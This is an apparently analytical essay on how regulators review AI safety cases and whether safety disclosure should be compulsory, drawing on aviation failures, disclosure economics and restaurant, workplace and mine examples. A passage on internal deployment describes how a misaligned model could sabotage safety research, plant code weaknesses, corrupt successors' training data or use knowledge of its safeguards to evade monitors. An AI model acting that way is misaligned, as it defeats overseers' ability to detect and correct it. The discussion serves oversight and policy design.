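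Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety cases lack a basic element, which is an account of the engineering decisions taken to reduce danger. AI developers mostly argue that a finished model is safe because tests before deployment found nothing wrong. An aircraft maker argues from its engineering decisions and uses tests as one part of the argument. An equivalent case for AI would begin before training, cover choices such as which dangerous material to leave out of the training data, and continue until the company retires the model. They fear that omitting this history leads to "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision the company has already made.

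The criticism fits DeepMind's case, which the outside reviewers also faulted for relying on product tests and offering no assurance about the organisation behind the product. It is less clear that a longer history would help a regulator. The example from Feakins and colleagues is a diagram of an argument about an unnamed system, so it can't show that a case with a longer history reveals more flaws, and such a case would take longer to read.

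With only 10 hours for this step, a reviewer should ask for a list of every hazard with its current status and a list of every test the developer ran, including those it left out of the filing. The developer can produce both lists quickly if it has kept proper records. The reviewer would still learn almost nothing about how the developer trained the model or who could have stopped the release.

### Recording confidence and deciding

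A reviewer with doubts about several steps needs a way to combine those doubts. Barrett and colleagues apply two methods to part of a cyber safety case, the claim that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. They assume, for illustration, a probability for each of the three things that must all happen for the claim to hold.

- The developer's monitoring detects the attack within one day (60 per cent).
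- Its staff revise the safety case within the next five days (90 per cent).
- The developer takes the model offline within one more day (80 per cent).

The product method multiplies the probabilities. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from one.

Product: 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.43

Sum of doubts: 1 − (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.3

Multiplying the three confidence figures is correct only if the three are independent, which is unlikely when the same staff and budget are behind all of them. Adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from 1 gives the lowest overall confidence that the three figures allow, however they are related.

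The full calculation has four more parts, which are assumptions linking the evidence to the claims and the claims to each other. They reduce the result to 0.2 by the product method and to 0 by the sum of doubts. Reaching 95 per cent confidence in the whole would require about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of the seven parts. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures for frontier AI, and the calculation covers only a fragment of a safety case.

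The results are low partly because the method lowers the total score with every additional step. A developer that sets out its reasoning fully therefore scores worse than one that skips half of it, and a regulator that approved cases above a fixed score would reward developers for writing shorter arguments.

To supply the probabilities, Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates, but used language models as the experts. They ran it 10 times on eight defeaters, and the standard deviation of the estimates for each defeater was only 4 to 7 percentage points. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not that it is accurate, since the same models may make the same mistake every time.

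Multiplying the probabilities is more useful for deciding what to fix. If better monitoring raised the first probability from 0.6 to 0.9, the product of the three would rise from 0.43 to 0.65. Making the second step certain would raise it only to 0.48. A reviewer can usually see which fix would help more without calculating, so the numbers are the first thing to drop when time is short, although filings are harder to compare without them.

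Even when time is short, the reviewer should keep a written record of the review, which can be a single page. It needs to state the claim as the reviewer understood it, the weakest steps, what the reviewer did not check, and what would change the decision. If it omits what was not checked, a later reader may mistake a quick look at part of the case for approval of the whole. With the record written, the reviewer can accept the case, accept a narrower claim, return the case for specific material, or reject it.

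### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

According to the inquiry's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems wrote the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, and the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft wrote the third. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The finished document classed the risk of fire from a hot-air duct as tolerable.

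BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, and the duct was among them. Haddon-Cave found that the company nevertheless gave the ministry and QinetiQ the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ supported them without reading them. Asking for the status of every hazard takes minutes and would have shown that the work was unfinished.

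Bruxelles2 (2009) reports the inquiry's finding that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. In the terms used earlier, the review rate was nominally 1, but the detection rate was close to zero. *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre) reports BAE's reply that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why the safety case left hazards open.

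Haddon-Cave made 90 recommendations. In 2010 the ministry created the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator separate from the teams that run aircraft programmes. Haddon-Cave also wanted "Risk Cases", which Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* describes as succinct, easy to understand and written in-house. The ministry reviewed and rejected the idea, according to Feakins and colleagues.

### The Boeing 737 MAX safety assessment

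The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had more power than the Nimrod's checkers, because no airline could fly the Boeing 737 MAX without its approval. It certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017. Within about two years, two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty sensor reading led an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic in its safety assessment, assuming that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. The FAA was responsible for checking the assessment, but it delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees.

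A Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to such an activation and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not give the FAA this result, and the FAA staff who assessed pilot training did not know that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds. The Nimrod's checkers could have found the problem in the documents they had, but the most important evidence about MCAS never reached the FAA staff who needed it. More time would have helped the FAA only if it had used that time to ask Boeing for test results.

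The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. If it did, a reviewer who checked only for compliance would have approved the aircraft, which strengthens the case for looking beyond compliance.

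The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors. The FAA also required new pilot training. A month later, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and lets the agency approve the company employees who act on its behalf. Those employees still do much of the certification work, so the FAA relies on them to recognise a worrying test result and report it.

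## Deciding whether disclosure must be compulsory

A law can compel companies to disclose results like the simulator test that Boeing kept from the FAA, but an argument from economics implies that most would disclose them anyway. If readers assume the worst about a company that keeps quiet, every company with a passable result gains by publishing it. Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. If the argument holds for AI, a regulator with few staff doesn't need a disclosure duty.

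### How silence becomes bad news

Suppose four developers have safety scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, where 4 is the safest. Each knows its own score. Customers know that there is one developer at each score, but not which developer has which score, and they pay more for a model they think is safer. If a developer stays silent about its score, customers value it at the average score of all the silent developers.

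If all four keep quiet, customers value each at 2.5. The developer with a 4 is worth more than that, so it publishes. The average of the remaining three falls to 2, which gives the developer with a 3 a reason to publish, and so on.

| Scores of the silent developers | Customers' estimate of each | Who publishes next |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | The developer with a 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | The developer with a 3 |
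| 1, 2 | 1.5 | The developer with a 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

The developer with a 1 never publishes, but customers now know its score anyway, so a disclosure law would add nothing.

The argument holds only if disclosure is truthful and places little burden on the developer. It also requires readers to know that the developer has the information and to work out what its silence implies.

### Why AI developers may stay silent

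The developer with a safety score of 4 gains by publishing it only if customers can believe it. Frontier developers mostly choose their own tests, run them themselves and describe the results in their own words. A developer with a score of 1 can pick an easier test and truthfully report full marks on it. If customers can't tell that result from a real 4, the safest developer gains little by publishing and may not do so.

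Disclosure also has drawbacks for developers, because good tests take staff and computing power, and a full account of them may help rivals or attackers. If publishing leaves a developer worse off by the equivalent of 0.6 points, those with a 4 and a 3 still publish. The developer with a 2 stays silent, because publishing would leave it with 1.4, while customers value the two silent developers at 1.5 each. The developer with a 1 benefits, because customers now think it is safer than it is. If the loss rises to 1.2 points, only the developer with a 4 publishes.

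Customers often don't know what a developer has tested. Suppose eight developers would score from 1 to 4 on a safety test, two at each score, but only one of each pair has run it. Those that tested and got a 3 or a 4 publish. The six silent developers are the four that ran no test and the two that tested badly, and their average score is 2.17. A developer that tested and got a 2 does better by keeping quiet, because customers who can't tell the silent developers apart will judge it by that average. When a system card doesn't mention biological weapons, the developer may have had a bad result, an innocent reason for secrecy, or no result.

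Some readers will not infer anything from a developer's silence, even when they could. In the example of the four developers, suppose that 70 per cent of customers ignore silence and assume an average score of 2.5, while the rest reason correctly. Customers' average estimate for a silent developer is then 2.2, so a developer with a score of 2 keeps quiet. If only 40 per cent of customers ignore silence, the average estimate falls to 1.9 and the developer publishes.

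The argument also depends on readers rewarding safety. A customer will pay more for a coding assistant that makes fewer mistakes, but the risk that a model helps a stranger build a weapon falls mostly on other people. If evidence of low risk doesn't raise sales, even the developer with a 4 has no commercial reason to publish it. This is probably the most serious failure for frontier AI, because better-informed customers would not correct it.

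### Experiments on silence and hidden quality

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested how people interpret non-disclosure. In a simple game, senders held private information and could disclose it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were right on average.

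In the experiment, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. That need for feedback is a problem for AI safety, because readers of a system card seldom learn what the developer left out. The experiment doesn't show whether expert reviewers would make the same mistake, but customers and investors are more likely to, because they read such documents less often.

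A government could try to make readers more suspicious of developers that stay silent, instead of forcing them to disclose. Policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence", according to an article on the economics site VoxEU. For AI, the regulator could publish a standard list of tests and show which developers have reported a result for each. If that cut the share of trusting customers in the example from 70 to 40 per cent, the developer with a 2 would publish without any legal duty. The list wouldn't help with risks that customers don't care about.

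The second experiment varies the quality of the information people receive and measures how they use it. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), Erlei, Cau and colleagues paid 330 people to make ten decisions in each of three tasks: judging whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems, which changed after every decision. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent. A correct decision earned 30 coins.

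Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and a third of the bad ones. Another group, with nine bad systems, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the good one with certainty.

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance of picking a bad one blindly | Chance if the label is high | Extra coins per task with the label |
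|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 12.5% | 36 |
| 6 | 60% | 33% | 24 |
| 9 | 90% | 75% | 8 (not statistically significant) |

The label therefore helped participants get about one more answer in ten right when few systems were bad, but had no clear effect when nearly all were. It changed which AI systems people chose, but not how often they used them. Among participants facing nine bad systems, those given full disclosure earned 91 coins more per task than those who saw only names. But even those with full disclosure delegated only 58 per cent of their decisions, although they could always find a system that was right nine times out of ten.

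Participants who saw only names also misjudged how common bad systems were. They guessed too high when there were three and too low when there were six or nine, and they hardly improved over 30 rounds. Customers in the unravelling argument start out knowing the average, so real readers may fall short of them in this way too.

Erlei and colleagues conclude that simple, enforceable disclosure rules may work better than complete but complicated reports. Their results support the claim that simple rules work more strongly than the claim that they work better than complete reports, because full disclosure helped far more than the label in the one market where they tried both. Their full disclosure also consisted of just two quality indicators, far less than a 120-page document. No seller in the experiment could decide what to reveal, so it can't show whether disclosure must be compulsory. It does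 show that an incomplete measure can be worth having if it applies to every product and nobody can fake it.

### Restaurant grades

Restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles County is a well-known example of compulsory disclosure. In November 1997 a local television channel showed hidden-camera film of dirty restaurant kitchens, and a month later the county voted to require restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. Inspectors had been visiting for years, so the main change was that diners could now see the results.

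In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie compared restaurants' inspection scores, revenue and hospital admissions before and after hygiene grades were introduced in January 1998. They estimated that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent. Revenue had not responded to hygiene before the change, but afterwards an A brought in 5 per cent more than a B.

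The last of these findings is probably wrong. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 1983–2009. A very large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced, and admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, they found almost the same apparent effect.

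In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. The fall is pronounced compared with the centre and north of the state but insignificant compared with the rest of the south, and they suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but it can't explain a decline that began about four years before the grades were introduced, and the outbreak is a better explanation.

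Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings. But Jin and Leslie had used the hospital figures to show that inspectors had not simply become more generous. Without those figures, higher scores are weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project describes other research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. If an AI regulator published a grade for each safety case, its reviewers could face similar pressure to inflate grades.

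Los Angeles County also allowed a rough comparison of compulsory and voluntary disclosure. Some cities in the county took months to adopt the display rule, and until then restaurants there received a grade card but could choose whether to display it. Jin and Leslie found only small differences in hygiene scores between the two systems. This may reflect unravelling, but they warn that restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory. That expectation was reasonable, since 80 per cent of the restaurants studied were in cities with the rule by the end of 1998.

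Maricopa County in Arizona, which made its grade cards voluntary in 2011, is a better test. The county's own inspectors produced the grades, so restaurants couldn't invent a good one. But Bederson, Jin and colleagues, in *Incomplete Disclosure*, found that only 58 per cent of later inspections led to a grade appearing online. Restaurants with worse results generally disclosed less often, as the theory predicts. Among those with an A, however, the best disclosed less often than the rest. Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants withheld their grades partly to show that they didn't need a card to prove their quality.

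If voluntary disclosure is incomplete even under such favourable conditions, it will probably be much less complete for AI safety cases, which cost more to produce and are harder to verify. Silence is also harder to interpret if the safest developers stay silent along with the most dangerous.

### Mines, workplaces and heart surgery

The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 American financial law, required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public elsewhere, so the law only made investors more likely to see them. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not have to report to the SEC. In an early draft of a study published in 2017, they found that the rule was associated with a fall of about 11 per cent in both safety citations and injuries. They also found signs that productivity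 fell, so the extra safety probably had a cost. According to Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, the study covered 151 registered owners, and one version put the fall in injuries at 13 per cent.

Investors did react to the information. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems*, an earlier version of the research, associates the disclosure of an "imminent danger" order, which inspectors issue for the most urgent hazards, with a 0.39 per cent fall in the company's value. For a company worth $100 billion, that would be $390 million, not far below the $500 million loss that deters the developer in the running example. However, AI investors may react quite differently.

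The strongest result comes from a study of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces. In 2009, OSHA began sending local media and trade publications press releases about violations that led to a fine of at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this threshold to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the violation itself, because workplaces just above and just below it should be much alike.

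After an OSHA press release, other workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. An AI regulator with few staff can't expect a similar ratio. The press releases affected nearby employers in the same industry, who may have known little about their risk of inspection, whereas the few frontier developers already watch each other closely. Press releases also can't replace inspections, because they need inspections to report. They can make each inspection deter more by adding to F and reminding other companies that they could be next.

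Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved because they feared costly reactions from their workers. The American Economic Association notes in a summary of the research that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers may reduce the effect. AI researchers may be better placed than most workers to punish an employer because they can easily find another job.

Report cards on heart surgery had the opposite result. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, Dranove and colleagues concluded in 2003 that the cards left society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients. A surgeon can lower a published death rate by operating better or by avoiding patients likely to die. Suppose a hospital treats 80 patients with a 1 per cent risk of death and 20 with a 10 per cent risk. Its expected death rate is 2.8 per cent. If it turns away half of the high-risk patients, the rate falls to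 2 per cent, although no operation has become safer and ten people who may badly need surgery have to go elsewhere. Report cards can adjust for how sick patients are, but only using signs of sickness recorded in the data.

### Simple measures, able audiences and little room for manipulation

These cases differ in three ways that seem to matter.

| | Measure | Who could act on it | How to look better without being safer |
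|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | One letter | Diners | Benefit from lenient inspectors |
| Mine records | Citations and danger orders | Investors | Difficult, as inspectors write the citations |
| OSHA press releases | A named violation and a fine | Workers | Difficult, as OSHA decides what to publish |
| Heart surgery report cards | Death rates | Patients and their doctors | Turn away the sickest patients |

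Simplicity alone is not enough, because a death rate is as easy to understand as a hygiene grade. The report cards failed because hospitals could change the death rate without improving the care it was supposed to measure. Four cases that differ in several ways are too few to show how much each feature contributes, but the pattern fits the experiments.

Presentation also affects whether an audience acts. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a trial with San Francisco and the review site Yelp. When Yelp displayed hygiene scores, customers' purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 per cent relative to the rest. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 per cent and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert. The mine records also had more effect once they were moved to where investors would look.

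Few AI safety disclosures have all three features. A system card is too long for most customers, and a single safety score would be simple but easy to manipulate if developers chose the tests. Developers can also train models for a published test. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem with six AI companies, their customers, investors and a regulator over 40 rounds. In the simulation, keeping the test questions and their weighting private narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most tests, but widened it on a few. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses rather than predictions, so it is only a modest reason to prefer private tests.

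The best candidates for compulsory disclosure are therefore facts that someone outside the company can confirm, such as whether an outside evaluator tested the version that went on sale or an earlier one, whether the developer ran every test it had listed in advance, and how many serious incidents the regulator has confirmed. None of these facts proves that a model is safe, but customers, employees and journalists can all understand them, and a false claim would be easy to disprove.

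Disclosure can stay voluntary where customers already reward it. A company has good reason to advertise that its model makes fewer coding errors, and buyers can check the claim. The case for compulsory disclosure is strongest where the harm falls on people other than the developer and its customers, or where nobody outside the company can tell whether it ran a test.

### Telling the public or only the regulator

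A disclosure duty can require developers to publish information or to send it confidentially to a regulator. Confidential disclosure suits test designs, security details and dangerous results. The regulator can also demand an answer, so it doesn't have to guess why a developer hasn't disclosed something. But only the regulator's staff will read it, while a published document can reach customers, investors, employees, rivals and independent researchers.

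The running example, with 4 reviews for 20 filings and a gain of $50 million, illustrates the trade-off. Suppose that full confidential records raise the detection rate, d, from 0.5 to 0.8, and that a public summary gives outsiders a separate 10 per cent chance of exposing the flaw. Both figures are invented.

| Duty | Chance of detection | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $500 million |
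| Confidential records, 4 reviews | 16% | $313 million |
| Confidential records, 2 reviews | 8% | $625 million |
| Public summary | 19% | $263 million |
| Both, with 4 reviews | 24% | $205 million |

The third row shows that confidential disclosure can make the developer less likely to be caught than before the duty existed. This happens if the extra records take so long to read that the regulator completes 2 reviews instead of 4. The public summary takes none of the reviewers' time, but its advantage here depends on outsiders having a real chance of finding the flaw. If developers remove everything informative before publishing, the chance of detection stays at 10 per cent.

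The table leaves out the effect on rivals. Public disclosure shows developers that their competitors are under scrutiny too, while a confidential filing reassures only the regulator.

For most safety cases, it makes sense to combine public and confidential disclosure. The developer would publish the claim, the main argument and a list of what it has withheld, and send the withheld material to the regulator. The regulator would then publish the outcome of each review. As with the part of the OSHA policy that worked, outsiders would learn what an inspector found without having to see or understand the confidential evidence.

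### The dispute over transparency washing

Companies are accused of "transparency washing" when they publish a lot about safety to look accountable but leave out the information needed to hold them to account. Critics can argue that disclosure laws encourage this, because developers comply by producing documents and legislators can say they have acted, while risky deployments go ahead as before.

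According to Ho and colleagues, the legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider called disclosure in general a "spectacular failure". Even they once accepted the Los Angeles restaurant grades as an exception. The fall in illness was the least reliable result attributed to those grades, yet it helped persuade other governments to copy them. Ho and colleagues found that officials or commentators cited it in 61 per cent of the debates they identified about adopting similar grades elsewhere.

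*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, makes the case for disclosure. It finds "systemic opacity" in the AI industry, including about how companies acquire data, test models before release and keep them secure. Policymakers can't write good rules for an industry they know so little about, so on this view publication is useful even before they have decided what the rules should be. Publication also gives employees and outside researchers a statement to compare with what they know.

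Following the principle of "trust but verify", Bommasani and colleagues want publication backed by independent checks of safety claims, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harm after release. Daniel Ho, whose re-analysis cast doubt on the restaurant findings, was one of their senior advisers. The group takes no position on any particular bill, and a legislature could easily adopt publication, the least demanding part of the package, and leave out the verification.

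The field evidence favours the critics when nobody verifies what companies publish. Restaurant grades, mine citations and OSHA press releases all publicised what government inspectors had found, so none of them tests a law that requires companies to describe their own safety, such as a duty to publish a safety framework or system card. The same evidence supports the California approach if someone outside the company checks the claims. A state that can't afford many inspectors would have to give outside evaluators enough access to check them, and protect those evaluators when they publish findings the developer dislikes.

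## Anticipating how developers adapt to a disclosure duty

Outside evaluators can check only what a developer gives them, and a disclosure duty may change what the developer can give. The developer can run fewer tests, keep a model inside the company, leave safety work to its customers, or do little more than satisfy the duty's wording. The evidence on all four responses is mostly theoretical. The formal results below come from mathematical models without data on AI companies, and the main source on internal deployment is a proposal for new disclosures.

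### Testing less

Suppose a safety test costs $2 million and has a 20 per cent chance of finding a flaw that the developer would gain $30 million by fixing. The developer expects to gain $4 million from testing (0.2 × $30 million − $2 million), so it runs the test. A new law then requires it to report any flaw it finds, and reporting delays the release at a cost of $40 million. Finding the flaw now leaves the developer $10 million worse off, so it expects to lose $4 million by testing (0.2 × −$10 million − $2 million). It therefore skips the test and still complies fully with the law, because it has found no flaw to report.

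If the flaw would do $200 million of harm to other people, the missing test costs them $40 million on average, ten times the loss the developer avoids.

Without a duty to disclose, testing carries little risk for the developer, because it can publish good results and withhold bad ones. The duty removes that choice, as intended, but it also removes part of the reason to test. The developer in the example will still test if reporting a flaw costs it less than $20 million. If a flaw harms only strangers and fixing it is worth just $5 million to the developer, testing has an expected loss of $1 million even without the duty. In that case the developer won't test whether or not the law requires disclosure.

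Stricter enforcement of the disclosure duty can leave the public worse off. If a developer has a 2 per cent chance of getting caught for hiding a flaw, and would lose $500 million, hiding costs it $10 million on average. It then expects to gain $2 million by testing, fixing any flaw quietly and reporting nothing. If the chance of getting caught rises to 10 per cent, hiding costs $50 million on average, more than the delay from reporting would cost. The developer would now report any flaw it found, so it stops testing, and a flaw it would have fixed in secret goes undiscovered.

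The more a developer suspects a flaw, the more the duty discourages it from testing, even though these are the developers who most need to test. A developer that thinks there is a 50% chance of a flaw expects to gain $13 million by testing without the duty, but to lose $7 million with it.

Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, find the opposite pattern when a company pays only after its product has done damage. The companies that suspect a problem then do the most testing. Poggi and Strulovici note that this pattern can fail to hold if the regulator charges companies according to their evidence, whether or not damage occurs. A delay after every reported flaw works roughly like such a charge.

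Poggi and Strulovici model liability rather than disclosure, but their model helps explain how much testing a company does when it can't pay for all the harm it may cause. The company gathers evidence about its product gradually, at a steady cost, and decides when to stop and whether to launch. Suppose it would earn $50 million from a launch and can lose at most $300 million, while the public would gain $100 million from a safe product and lose $1 billion from a dangerous one. If no more testing were possible, the company would launch whenever the chance of damage was below one in six, but the public would want it to launch only if the chance was below one in ten. Poggi and Strulovici prove that the company also stops testing too early in such cases, even if the penalty is as high as the company can pay.

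Since the penalty can't go any higher, one proposal is to lower it for companies that gathered strong evidence of safety before launching. A careless company would still pay the full $300 million after an accident. This can produce more testing than a fixed penalty. But the regulator would have to learn, after the accident, how strong the company's evidence was at launch, so developers would have to keep test records that they can't alter. Victims of a careful developer would also receive less money from the penalty.

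Courts sometimes reach a similar result by rejecting ignorance as an excuse. Poggi and Strulovici cite a 2019 case in which a California court made Sherwin-Williams pay hundreds of millions of dollars over lead paint, essentially because paint makers "knew or should have known" that it was dangerous.

An AI regulator can act earlier by requiring developers to test as well as disclose. In the example, a developer that skips the test avoids a $4 million loss, so an expected penalty slightly above that is enough to deter this. Checking that a test took place is quick, so the regulator can do it for all 20 filings. If it checked only 4, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million, still much less than the $500 million needed to deter a risky deployment.

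The developer will then choose a bad test over a good one if the law accepts either. Suppose a $500,000 test finds the same flaw only 2 per cent of the time. The developer expects to lose $700,000 by running it, less than it would lose by running the good one. The duty therefore has to cover the quality of the test, for example by letting the regulator or an outside evaluator choose the test or decide how hard the testers should try. This brings back some of the disadvantages of specific rules, including the need to update them.

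The regulator can also reduce what a developer loses by reporting. If it decides within days when a developer reports a flaw together with a working fix, and this cuts the cost of the delay from $40 million to $15 million, the developer in the example expects to gain $1 million by testing. The faster decision only makes sense if the fix works, so somebody has to check it.

### Moving risk inside the company

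If a disclosure duty begins when a model goes on sale, the developer can avoid it by not selling the model. Suppose a model is worth $100 million to its developer if released and $60 million if only the developer's own staff use it. If the duty applies only to releases and costs the developer $50 million, releasing the model is worth $50 million, so the developer keeps it internal. If the same duty also covers internal use, internal use is worth only $10 million, so the developer releases the model. But if the internal part of the duty is not enforced in practice and costs only $5 million, internal use is worth $55 million, so the developer keeps the model internal, where few outsiders can see it.

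This response becomes more attractive as models do more of a company's research and programming. Developers may more often do it less deliberately, using a model internally for months and preparing the required documents only shortly before release. By then, much of the risk may already have passed or caused harm.

Internal use protects the public from customers who would misuse a model. But the model may have access to things no customer does, such as training systems and the weights of other models. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that a misaligned or compromised model could manipulate safety research, insert weaknesses into code, or corrupt the training data of its successors. The developer might later release a successor with a truthful safety case that omits the problem because nobody at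 the company knows about it.

Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it performs privileged tasks, such as AI research, creating training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's core systems, even if customers can use it too. Other definitions cover only models that nobody outside the company can use, so a developer could escape a law based on them by giving a few customers access.

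Existing rules in California and the EU touch on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues say the rules don't specify what developers should disclose about it. They propose disclosures in four areas, with examples in the table.

| Area | What the developer would disclose | What a regulator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The share of its internal computing for running models that goes to those doing privileged tasks | Whether more of the important work is moving inside |
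| Use | How long models work without a person steering them, and what share of changes to its training systems an expert reviews | How far an error could spread before anyone noticed |
| Safeguards | Whether it has tried to make a model fool its monitors | Whether the monitoring is likely to work |
| Governance | Which uses it forbids, and roughly how many employees have access | Who could misuse the model |

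The share of computing that a developer uses internally is probably the best sign that a disclosure duty has shifted risk from public releases to internal use. If that share jumps soon after a law on public releases takes effect, the regulator has a reason to ask why. The jump could also have an innocent cause, such as a new model that is unusually good at programming.

Developers have reasons to object to disclosure. A disclosed figure could reveal a company's research strategy and lead rivals to speed up their internal work, and a misaligned model could use details of its safeguards to get around them. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that developers publish only summaries and share the details only with regulators or trusted outsiders. Developers would report test scores after each major internal update, or every 90 days if that is sooner.

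Charnock and colleagues are less convincing on another objection, that developers may fear regulators will dislike what they learn about internal practices. They concede that confidentiality can't remove this risk, and answer that finding worrying uses early is in a developer's own interest. It often is, but a developer that expects a report to cause a long delay is in the same position as the one that stopped testing, and may prefer not to ask how its staff use the model.

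Outsiders can find problems in a company's systems if they have access to them. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Three weeks is about 120 working hours, a third of the time per filing in the earlier illustration. This was a single exercise that Anthropic had agreed to, so it is weak evidence of how easily an inspector would find problems at a company that didn't want to be inspected.

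The most direct countermeasure is to start the duty when a developer first uses a model for a privileged task, whether or not it plans a release. Incident reporting can cover some of what the filings miss. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the AI law think tank LawAI, notes that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the July break-in at Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. But a company can report an incident only after something has gone wrong and the company has noticed it.

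### Leaving safety work to customers

Many companies build products on a frontier developer's model. For example, a software company might adapt a model for hospitals and add its own safety measures. A government that wants to regulate uses rather than the underlying technology might place duties only on this downstream firm. The upstream frontier developer may then do less safety work.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses this possibility as a game in which the players move in a fixed order. The game includes minimum safety standards, or floors, but no disclosure.

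1. The regulator announces a safety floor for the upstream developer, the downstream firm, or both.
2. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model and raises its safety from 0 to some level x.
4. The downstream firm adapts the model and raises its safety to a final level y.

In the simplest version, revenue equals y, the developer spends x² on safety, and the downstream firm spends (y − x)². Either company can walk away, which leaves both with nothing. We assume here that they split the revenue equally.

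Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the safety level, because any further increase would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The final safety level is 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for the downstream firm alone. The product already exceeds this floor, but the developer realises that it can invest nothing and the downstream firm will still have to reach 0.49. The downstream firm does so because it earns 0.245 and spends 0.2401, which is slightly better than walking away. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the product is less safe than it was without the law.

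The table shows how the result changes with the floor.

| Floor | Developer adds | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.38, downstream only | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 0.49, downstream only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1, downstream only | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
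| 0.5 upstream and 1 downstream | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

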